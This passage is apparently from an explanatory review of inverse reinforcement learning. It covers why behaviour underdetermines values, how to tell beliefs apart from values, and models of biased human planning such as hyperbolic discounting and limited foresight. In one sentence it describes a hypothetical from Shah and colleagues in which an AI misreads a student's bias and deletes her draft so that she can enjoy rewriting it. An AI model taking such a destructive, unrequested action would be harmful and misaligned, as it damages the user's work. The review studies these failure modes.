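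Knowing the planner doesn't remove all ambiguity either. Suppose the observer knows that she follows noisy rationality and knows how her environment works. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result from econometrics and machine learning: her behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a "potential", an amount Φ(s) attached to each state. Write β for the discount factor, the weight she gives to the next step compared with this one. The reward functions r and

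r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

lead to identical behaviour. Roughly speaking, r′ might pay her 3 for going through the kitchen door and charge her 3 when she leaves the kitchen, so that the payments cancel.

This is harmless as long as the house stays as it is. If a builder moves the door so that it opens on to the garden, r′ still gives 3 for going through it but never subtracts anything for leaving the kitchen. A system maximising r′ would send her round in circles to collect the reward. Once the planner is known, more observation helps, because she won't walk in circles in the altered house, and that is evidence against r′. Econometricians can also assume in advance the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call that action a "normalizing alternative".

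How much behaviour reveals depends heavily on what the observer assumes about planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, it can work out which action she likes best in each state but generally cannot tell how she ranks the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can bound its error for the whole reward function by an amount that depends on how often she visits each state.

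*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer can only partly infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when the agent is optimal and the observer can see its utility. The observer can therefore only partly predict the agent's choices in new conditions.

| Source of the ambiguity | Does it matter? | Does observing more environments help? |
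|---|---|---|
| Units of the reward function | No | No, but nothing is lost |
| Too few environments, agent optimal | Yes, when conditions change | Yes, and it can remove the ambiguity |
| Potentials, planner known | Only when conditions change | Yes |
| Planner unknown | Yes, even in familiar conditions | Not without a further assumption |

### Objections and replies

Description length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in some languages their claim is plainly false. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible split and every other split takes millions of symbols. The shortest programs for the same task in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language "reasonable" is a long-standing open question. Armstrong and Mindermann answer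 that the six operations are short in the languages people actually use. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that compares each action with the best one so far. This answer is convincing for those languages. The specially designed language wouldn't solve the problem either, because its designer would already need to know the sensible split.

**The size of the constant.** NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published its reviews. The third reviewer called the central insight novel and important but complained that the submitted draft gave no upper limit for the constant (now c). Each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, so if c is large, a split can be "among the simplest" and still have an enormous number of simpler alternatives. The final paper gives no figure either, and requires only that c seem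 intuitively low enough.

The same reviewer objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that the sensible split is complex. The authors' response convinced the reviewer, who raised the score. The final version replaces the formal assumption with the conjecture. The reviewer was not persuaded that the bound on regret was new, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and advised the authors to emphasise the argument about simplicity.

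The first reviewer noted that the paper makes strong claims about human irrationality but includes no experiments with people. The theorems don't need such experiments, because they hold for any policy. But the conjecture is about real people, so evidence about how compactly a program can describe their behaviour would bear on it directly.

**Current methods work.** That reviewer also pointed out that existing techniques perform well enough, though nobody expects them to recover the true reward function. Rawat and Rust provide good evidence for this. They describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of IRL. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that IRL can do well on well-specified problems. This doesn't contradict their theorem,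 because such a system has a built-in planner, and driving is one of the narrow domains where Christiano accepts a simple planner. But if many drivers avoided a quicker road out of mistaken habit, the system would record a preference for the slower one.

**Every theory has rivals that fit the evidence equally well.** No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Armstrong discusses this case in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* and argues that in physics the choice makes no practical difference, since an engineer would get the same answers from either theory. But two accounts of a person's values that predict the same behaviour can lead to vastly different outcomes once a machine starts to maximise those values.

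In an example from a comment under the post, a machine might infer that a man's coffee drinking is a mistake and that he would be better off with less. It might also infer that his avoidance of heroin is a mistake, since he would show every sign of wanting it once he had tried it. Both inferences fit his behaviour, but only the first would lead the machine to assist him well.

People are good at judging what others want and where they have slipped up, and these judgements often agree, which is puzzling if behaviour can't settle such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that they go beyond simplicity and were not learned by observation. In an appendix on a poker player,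 they suggest that the workings of a person's decision process might supply evidence to use alongside these assumptions.

The reply explains why observers agree, but agreement doesn't make them right. Two people with the same upbringing may make the same mistake about a stranger, and Miller's results suggest that agreement weakens between cultures. A machine could learn to predict people's judgements of one another by watching them, but those judgements are more behaviour, like Bob's answers about his smoking. Treating them as evidence of what someone values is itself a normative assumption.

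## Telling beliefs apart from values

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who doesn't know how a person plans. But an observer who was certain that the person planned perfectly could still get her values wrong, because her actions also depend on her beliefs. A perfect planner multiplies the value of each outcome by how probable she thinks it is. Her choices reflect these products, and many different pairs of values and probabilities have the same product.

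Suppose Ruth and Clara each choose between two cafés. Café B is certainly open, and going there is worth 0.8 to each of them. Café A may be closed, in which case the trip is worth nothing. Ruth is fairly sure that A is open and likes it slightly better than B. Clara loves A but doubts that it is open.

| | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that A is open | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Worth of A if it is open | 1 | 3 |
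| Expected worth of going to A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected worth once she learns that the chance is 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Where she then goes | B | A |

Both walk to café A, and will keep doing so as long as their beliefs stay the same. Noise in their choices doesn't help the observer tell them apart either. Under noisy rationality with α = 1, each picks A about 52% of the time, because the formula uses only the difference between 0.9 and 0.8. Their choices differ only when they learn that the chance is 0.5.

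Suppose the observer infers from the frequency of their choices that a trip to A is worth 0.9 to each of them, and assumes that they know the true chance of 0.5. It will conclude that the café itself is worth 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to both. An assistant that relied on this figure would send both of them to A. That suits Clara, but Ruth gets 0.3 less per trip on average than she would by going to B.

### Wrong assumptions about what people know

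At the closed café, the observer overestimated what the woman knew. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer can also underestimate what someone knows, and may then see a good plan as irrational. Assuming full knowledge is reasonable in narrow tasks, such as picking a favourite photo from several on a screen, but people rarely have all the relevant information.

One of their examples is a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects. An assistant should tell her about the evidence if she has a false belief, show her the label if she has mixed up the bottles, and leave her alone if she wants the side effects. An observer who assumes that she knows what the pill is and what it does can only conclude that she wants the side effects.

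The forgotten passwords are a harder case. In the usual models, a person's beliefs change only when she observes something new, so adding uncertainty about what she knew at the start isn't enough to account for forgetting.

People can also be wrong about which actions are open to them. The post *Data for IRL* describes someone who takes the long way round because she has never heard of a short cut. IRL may then infer a reward somewhere along the longer route to explain her choice. The post distinguishes this from bad planning, since she plans well given the routes she knows.

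### Inferring beliefs and values together

Evans and colleagues treat the beliefs as one more unknown. They apply Bayes' rule as Ramachandran and Amir do, but to every combination of beliefs, utilities, discounting and noise instead of to reward functions alone. They use flat priors over a limited range, so every value in that range starts out equally probable.

In one example, a man takes a roundabout route past a closed Noodle Shop to a Vegetarian Café. If he was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, his walk is most probable when he likes noodles a great deal. If he didn't think it was open, the walk is equally probable whether he likes noodles or not. The algorithm therefore reports which values go with which beliefs, rather than a single answer. It also gives some probability to a third explanation, that he took the detour to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop.

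Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. They showed 40 people this walk, and 31 others a walk in which the man eats at a doughnut shop although another is closer to his starting point. The judges didn't know what he knew or liked, and explained his behaviour in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories and translated each into the model's terms. For example, "He thought the Noodle Shop was open" became a belief, with probability above 0.85, that it was open. For both walks, the model and the judges agreed on the three highest-scoring categories. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences scored higher than those based on temptation.

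In another experiment, 120 people learned that the man had accurate knowledge and saw two earlier walks suggesting that he preferred the Vegetarian Café. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. Learning what the man knew probably helped change the explanation, but seeing the earlier walks may have too.

This is modest evidence for the method. With only four categories, agreeing on the top three means little more than agreeing on which comes last. The man is also fictional, so the experiments show that the algorithm's inferences are much like people's, but not that either are right about anyone's values. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

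Joint inference also doesn't remove the ambiguity between Ruth and Clara. Both explanations make their walks equally probable, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of the explanations' probabilities the same as in the prior. The method does give an explicit estimate of the uncertainty, which an assistant can use to decide what to ask.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

If the observer already knew that café A was worth 1 to Ruth, it could work out her belief by dividing 0.9 by 1. Reddy, Dragan and Levine apply this idea to people's beliefs about what their actions will cause in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They first infer how a person thinks the world works by watching her perform tasks whose goals they know. They then use those beliefs to interpret her behaviour when they don't know her goal.

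Their method assumes noisy rationality, but with the transition probabilities T that she believes in rather than the real ones:

Q(s, a) = expected value under T of [R(s, a, s′) + β × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions a

Here β is the discount factor, and V accounts for noise in her later choices too. The reward function R is known and differs between tasks, while T is the same in all of them. A program searches for the T that makes her recorded actions most probable.

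A single task isn't enough to show what a person believes the buttons do. If she is always trying to reach the same square on a grid, the program can explain anything she does by assuming she thinks every button leads straight there. That explanation fails when she has to reach different squares on different occasions. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the program to beliefs in which each button does something that some button really does. The program can then assume that she mistakes "left" for "down", but not that she expects either to carry her straight across the grid.

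They tested the method on simulated users of a grid of 49 squares. Each user had wrong beliefs about the four direction buttons but otherwise acted almost optimally. With 1,000 demonstrations for each task, the program learned these beliefs accurately. It did better when it had data from more tasks, and when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square rather than differently from square to square. In another simulation, the user moved an object as if it had no inertia, a mistake that people make about real objects, and the program recovered that belief correctly.

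Reddy and colleagues then used the grid to compare three ways of inferring an unknown reward function:

- Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the rewards.
- IRL that used the beliefs learned from the earlier tasks recovered accurate rewards.
- A program that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the method with two stages.

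They say that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the goals, which is extra information rather than a better way of analysing the same behaviour.

The study also included 12 human players of Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The program compared the players' actions against 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the actions would have made more sense in a slower game than the real one. It then helped the players by inferring where they expected each action to take them and choosing the action that would take them there in the real game. Each player completed 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. They landed successfully far more often with it and crashed far less.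 Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the players had a false belief about the game's speed. Someone who knew the true speed but couldn't react in time might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The program's help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may make the game easier whatever the player believes. The human study tested only whether the program could assist the players. The evidence that learned beliefs lead to better inferences about unknown rewards comes entirely from simulations.

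The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, and in the tasks with continuous movement it described them with only a few numbers. It further assumes that what the person learned to expect in the training tasks carries over to a new task. That is plausible for the controls of a spacecraft but less so for, say, a patient's beliefs about medicine. The observer would also struggle to find medical tasks in which the patient's goals are known.

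### What economists assume, and what they measure

Rawat and Rust show how far behaviour falls short by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. By their count, the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that produce it contain

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

With 10 states and 3 actions, that is 20 numbers to learn from and 321 to find, of which 300 are beliefs. (The count is slightly too high, because the probabilities of moving from a state to each possible next state must add up to 1, but this hardly changes the picture.)

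Economists usually separate beliefs from values by assuming rational expectations. If people's beliefs are correct, the observer can estimate them by recording what happens after each action. If it also knows the discount factor and the reward of one action in each state, it can calculate all the other rewards from the policy. Rawat and Rust also report a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies her rewards up to a constant. But this holds only if her beliefs are correct in both environments. Observing Ruth in another town won't reveal how much she likes café A if she is equally wrong about the opening hours there.

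Rawat and Rust point out that newer "model-free" IRL methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. These methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating transition probabilities. They treat the actual consequences of people's actions as the ones people expected. If Ruth walks to a café for coffee and finds it closed, the program treats her as having expected a wasted trip.

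When rewards are known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour, as Reddy and colleagues did. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, in which a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By assuming these rewards and restricting the form that beliefs could take, the researchers could identify how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argue that the players' poor choices came from distorted beliefs. If even professionals misjudge a situation they have been in thousands of times, it is risky to assume that most people have rational expectations.

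However, Rawat and Rust also describe models that researchers fitted to the control group in a field experiment and that then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. They add that some predictions are the same whichever of the possible rewards and beliefs are correct. For example, if café B closed for good, the observer could predict that Ruth and Clara would both still go to A, even without knowing what either of them believed. The observer could not predict what they would do after reading an accurate notice on the door.

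In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski proposes tackling the problem more directly, by asking people what they expect and recording their answers as probabilities. He observes that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations. Suppose a boy leaves school at 16. He may care little about money, or he may think that staying on would not raise his pay. A researcher could ask him how likely he is to earn more than a certain amount if he stays and if he leaves.

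According to Manski, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents since the early 1990s how probable they think significant events in their own lives are. The answers can replace an assumption about expectations or test it. If people's stated probabilities match the true ones, researchers have evidence for rational expectations and don't have to assume it for convenience.

An error in the stated belief carries over to the inferred value, though. If Clara says 0.3, the observer divides 0.9 by 0.3 and correctly concludes that café A is worth 3 to her. If she isn't used to thinking in probabilities and says "fifty-fifty", the observer gets 1.8. The observer also has to assume that she understands the question and answers honestly. This is a much weaker assumption than her being right about the café, and the observer can test it by asking the same question in several ways.

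### Beliefs about unfamiliar situations

Someone may understand her usual surroundings perfectly and still have beliefs about new ones that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Bellot and colleagues study this problem for AI systems, but their results apply to anything that acts as if it maximises expected utility under a causal model. Their main assumption, "grounding", is that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. This is like assuming rational expectations, but only in familiar conditions. In their basic setting, the observer can also see how much utility the agent gets.

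In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between an old treatment, after which 40% of patients do well, and a new one, after which 60% do. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The paper constructs two causal models that both match everything the AI has experienced, but they differ on what happens if all the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In one model, the new treatment then succeeds for 80% of patients and the old one for 20%. In the other, the new one succeeds for 40% and the old one for 80%. An observer can't tell from the AI's past decisions which model it relies on, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose once patients take the second drug.

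The past decisions do narrow the possibilities. Before the second drug, 40% of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. Those among them who did well make up 40% of all patients under the new treatment and 20% under the old one. Nothing in the AI's experience shows how the remaining 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for the new treatment, none of them do well on it and all of them do well on the old one:

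lowest possible advantage of the new treatment = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the best case for it, the reverse is true:

highest possible advantage = (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8

So the AI may believe that the new treatment is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. Without its past decisions and their outcomes, the range would run from −100 to 100. If the relevant blood pressure had been more common among the original patients, the range would have been narrower, and the observer might have been able to rule out one treatment.

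The range also narrows if the observer knows that the AI predicts correctly in several environments, such as hospitals where doctors have already controlled some of the relevant factors. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The observer needs some information about the new conditions and about what the AI has been told of them.

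The observer must also account for values when it can't see the agent's true utility, as is usually the case with people. Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour places no limits on what the agent will do in new conditions if the observer knows nothing about how that utility relates to anything it can measure. Partial knowledge of this relationship restores some limits. Suppose that whenever a medical test shows a good result, the AI agrees with probability at least 0.9 that the patient is well. The lowest possible advantage of the new treatment is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer could see the utility and −1 when it knew nothing about the relationship.

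Even an observer who knows the utility cannot infer some beliefs from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider one definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have turned out equally well for the person had they belonged to a different group. They prove that behaviour can never establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or unfair in this sense. Such beliefs concern what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, and no choice or outcome depends on that.

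### Data that help

Since Ruth and Clara behave differently only when their information changes, an observer should look for occasions when it does. Suppose a reliable notice gives a different chance each morning that café A will be open. Ruth goes there only when the chance is above 0.8, and Clara whenever it is above about 0.27. At the point where each of them switches, the two cafés are equally attractive, so

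worth of A = 0.8 / chance at which she switches

This gives a value of 1 for Ruth and 3 for Clara. Their earlier choices showed that a trip to A was worth 0.9 to each of them, so the observer can conclude that Ruth had believed the chance was 0.9 and Clara had believed it was 0.3.

The calculation works only if the person believes the notice. If Ruth is told that A has a 0.5 chance of being open but trusts her own experience more, her belief might fall only from 0.9 to 0.85. She would still go to A, and an observer who thought she had accepted the figure would conclude that the café was worth more than 1.6 to her. The observer could catch this mistake by asking her, after the correction, how likely she thinks A is to be open. The correction must also not change her values. A notice that café A is often shut because its owner is ill may change how much she wants to go there as well as how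 likely she thinks it is to be open.

When nobody can correct people's beliefs, differences in what people know can serve the same purpose. An observer might compare customers who pass the café's sign on their way with customers who don't. The comparison only works if the two groups have similar tastes, and they may not, because people who love café A are more likely to go past and check. Differences that arise by chance, such as when the sign falls down for a week, are therefore more useful.

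The same approach helps with the woman who takes the ineffective drug. If she stops after seeing the label, she probably picked up the wrong pill. If she stops only after reading about the trials, she probably believed it worked. If she carries on, the observer can ask her how likely she thinks it is to help. If she says it has no chance of working, she may want the side effects, or she may be taking it out of habit, which would be a fault in her planning rather than her beliefs.

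## Choosing or learning a model of human planning

Even an observer that knows exactly what a person believes needs a planner, a model of how she chooses actions, to infer what she values. Every choice of planner is a compromise between realism and clear conclusions about values. A perfectly rational planner gives clear conclusions, but it doesn't allow for mistakes, so the observer must conclude that people who buy lottery tickets or don't wear seat belts value doing so. A more realistic planner allows for laziness, temptation and bad arithmetic, but each of these is another way to explain an action without referring to values, so the action reveals less about them. A planner flexible enough to describe any mistake can predict a person's actions without representing her values at all.

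### Noisy rationality

The simplest option is to adopt the formula for noisy rationality and choose a value for α, which measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. Take the café customer who orders coffee 73% of the time and tea otherwise. With two options, the formula becomes

ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 = α × (worth of coffee − worth of tea)

Her orders fix only the product on the right. Coffee may be worth 1 more than tea to a customer with α = 1, or 10 more to a customer with α = 0.1 who hardly pays attention when she orders. Watching her for another year would make the product more precise but wouldn't separate its two parts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the general formula for any number of options, where p(a) is how often she chooses option a:

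R(a) = (1/α) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options) + constant

Anyone who uses it has to supply α.

This does no harm if α is the same for all her choices, because changing it then only changes the units of her values. But people take more care over some choices than others. Suppose the customer orders drinks absent-mindedly, with α = 0.1, and picks her seat carefully, with α = 3. Coffee is worth 10 more to her than tea, and a seat by the window is worth 1 more than a seat by the door. She will order coffee 73% of the time and sit by the window 95% of the time. An observer who assumes α = 1 for both choices will infer that coffee is worth 1 more than tea and the window 3 more than the door. An assistant that uses these figures to choose between coffee by the door and tea by the window will pick the tea, which is worth 9 less to her. To estimate α for drinks, the observer needs choices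 where it already knows the value of some difference between the options, such as her orders before and after a rise in the price of coffee.

Systematic mistakes cause more trouble. A man who would be better off eating less sugar passes a doughnut shop every evening and goes in 80% of the time. With α = 1, the observer infers that going in is worth ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 more to him than walking past. This estimate has a standard error of 0.25 after 100 evenings and 0.025 after 10,000, so more data make the observer surer of a preference the man doesn't have. Another positive α would change the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. A negative α would reverse the preference, but would also imply that the man dislikes most of what he chooses in the rest of his life.

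The formula also makes the odd assumption that a person knows exactly what every option is worth to her and makes mistakes only when choosing between them. Many real mistakes begin before the choice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

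### Naming the bias

If the observer knows which mistake people tend to make, it can build that mistake into the planner. IRL researchers have most often modelled a bias about time. As Shah and colleagues describe, people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they sometimes take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. Hyperbolic discounting describes such reversals by giving a reward t days away a weight of 1 / (1 + k × t). With k = 0.2, the $100 and the $110 are worth 14.3 and 15.3 at first, but 100 and 91.7 on the day the $100 is due. Most IRL methods instead assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so preferences never reverse.

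Steinhardt and Evans show what can happen when an observer leaves out this bias. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she delayed. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer knows the utility of working and has to infer R.

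A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. A hyperbolic discounter may well do what Alice did. Say that R is 2.5 and arrives one day after she works, and that k is 1. Leaving aside the tiny cost of delay, she compares

work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

Tomorrow looks better every day until the ninth, when the only alternative is to skip the task, which is worth 0.

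Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to Alice's choices. The first assumes that she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the task, its estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because it now attributes all nine days of choices to a high level of noise. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, and it never assigns a high probability to R being below 1. An assistant that relied on the first model might cancel the task on day six. It would also have learned almost nothing from nine days of data about how much the task matters to her.

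Alice is invented and her behaviour suits the second model, so this example is an illustration rather than a test. The second model's advantage is also modest, since it mainly avoids giving high probability to a wrong conclusion.

It also needs data that follow the same people over time, both online and offline. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most records are snapshots of many different people. If 10% of students are writing their papers on a given day, a snapshot doesn't show whether the others have finished, will start tomorrow or don't care. Some companies follow the same users for years, but only online. Their logs may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she was reading them for.

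Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. An observer who explained the graduate student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that draws this conclusion and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Which values a biased planner reveals

Hyperbolic discounting alone doesn't determine how someone plans, because she also has to deal with the fact that her preferences will change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of joining a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits that follow are worth 30, with one step of time between each. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, but exercising doesn't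 once the membership is paid for:

before joining: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

once a member: −16 + 30/2 = −1

What happens next depends on which of three planners the person has:

- A resolute planner keeps to the preferences it started with, so she joins and exercises.
- A naive planner doesn't foresee the change, so she joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated planner foresees it, so she never joins.

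To an observer, the sophisticated person looks just like someone with no interest in getting fit. Skalse and Abate do not try to determine which of the three describes people best.

If a person is a noisy version of the naive or sophisticated planner, an observer who knows the person's planner, discounting and level of noise can learn their reward function from their behaviour up to a potential, as under ordinary noisy rationality. The definition of a potential has to fit the planner, though, and there is no simple formula for it as there is under exponential discounting. The proofs cover environments in which every course of action ends after a limited number of steps.

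The remaining ambiguity matters once an assistant tries to correct the bias. For example, two men might both be naive planners with k = 1 and face the same choices about a gym. The first has the rewards in Skalse and Abate's example. The second likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
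| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of joining, as he sees it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising, as he sees it once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan if he did not discount | Join and exercise (worth 13) | Join and go home (worth 1) |

With α = 1, each man joins 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time. The observer can't tell the two men apart, even with complete knowledge of their planner. An assistant should urge the first man to exercise and leave the second alone.

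Skalse and Abate prove that this difficulty is general. For nearly every environment of the kind they study, and for any reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The theorem's only exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches the exponential rate. An observer may therefore describe a bias perfectly and still not know what the person would do without it, which is a serious limit because the purpose of naming biases was to correct for them.

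### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether the planner could be learned from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning an unrestricted planner together with the rewards.

Their planner is a neural network that takes in a map of the environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Its structure imitates value iteration, a standard method that finds the value of each state by repeatedly looking one step ahead. A program can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until the network's policy matches what the person did, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards to the same end.

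The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, as Reddy and colleagues did when they inferred beliefs. It trains the network on those tasks, then freezes the network and infers the rewards in the other tasks.

The second algorithm works without known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It generates random environments, computes what an optimal agent would do in them and trains the network to copy that agent. It then uses the network to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour. The assumption determines only where this adjustment starts, and the algorithm doesn't constrain the network to stay near that starting point.

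Shah and colleagues tried both on simulated agents moving around grids of 196 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Two agents discounted hyperbolically, one naive and the other sophisticated. A myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and an underconfident agent underestimated it. The sixth agent was optimal, and each of the six also had a noisy version. For every agent, the researchers inferred a reward function, worked out the best policy for it and measured what share of the maximum true reward that policy earned. The first two columns below average their results for the individual agents.

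| Planner used to infer the rewards | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network started near optimality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

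Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption, but much of the gain came from finding out whether the agent was noisy. An observer who knew only whether the agent was noisy, and picked the matching assumption, would have scored 86.6% and 84.8%, almost as high as the network started near optimality. Learning the bias itself clearly helped with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the network trained on known rewards scored over 98% for both, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed noisy rationality.

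With an optimal agent, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learned planners recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural networks as planners "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases, and they recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. The exact calculation also did better than the learned planners for noiseless agents with biases, even though it ignored those biases. This may be due to the task, since an agent that ends up on the best square shows where that square is, whatever detours it took. But people's behaviour is noisy, and for most of the noisy agents the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners.

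The study also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together from a random start, the result predicted the actions of all twelve agents on new maps better than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. A developer who chose between these methods by testing their predictions would therefore have picked one of the two worst at inferring rewards. The 2.6% figure was the same for every agent, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the reward function, like the indifferent planner in the theorem.

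These were small simulations without any people. The assumption of a constant planner is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, someone who drives cautiously may be overconfident about deadlines.

### Learners and limited foresight

Several methods from 2026 replace the assumption that people plan optimally with a model more specific than a general-purpose network. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the person is getting better at choosing. Its example is someone who is still learning which films she likes and tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

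In one version, she is noisily rational about her current estimates of the films' value to her, which approach the true values over time. The observer counts her choices and applies the formula with logarithms given earlier. If her errors over T choices add up to no more than a fixed multiple of √T, the observer's errors add up to little more than that. The observer's average error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller. The guarantee is weak if she hardly ever chooses some of the options, and the observer must still know α.

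Under the paper's weaker assumption, that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero, the observer is guaranteed only to find her favourite genre. The proof uses someone who always watches thrillers. Her choices are perfect whether she likes only thrillers or likes every genre equally, so the observer cannot tell which is true.

The paper proves these results and reports no experiments. Its assumption suits people who are new to a task, but not the man at the doughnut shop if he is no better at resisting after ten years.

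*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance depends on the situation. Its program trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10. Each planner uses a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its limit. A separate component learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

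The researchers used records of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what the person did, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Distance that varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
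| Distance that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling people as having limited foresight improved the predictions, and letting that foresight vary from moment to moment added another three or four percentage points. Plain imitation still predicted best, so the case for the method depends on whether its reward function is closer to what people value.

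The study offers little evidence on that question. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on the street and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the street and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. The more realistic planner therefore changed the predictions noticeably but the inferred values only a little. The standard method may already have had the values roughly right, or both methods may be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent measure of what the participants valued.

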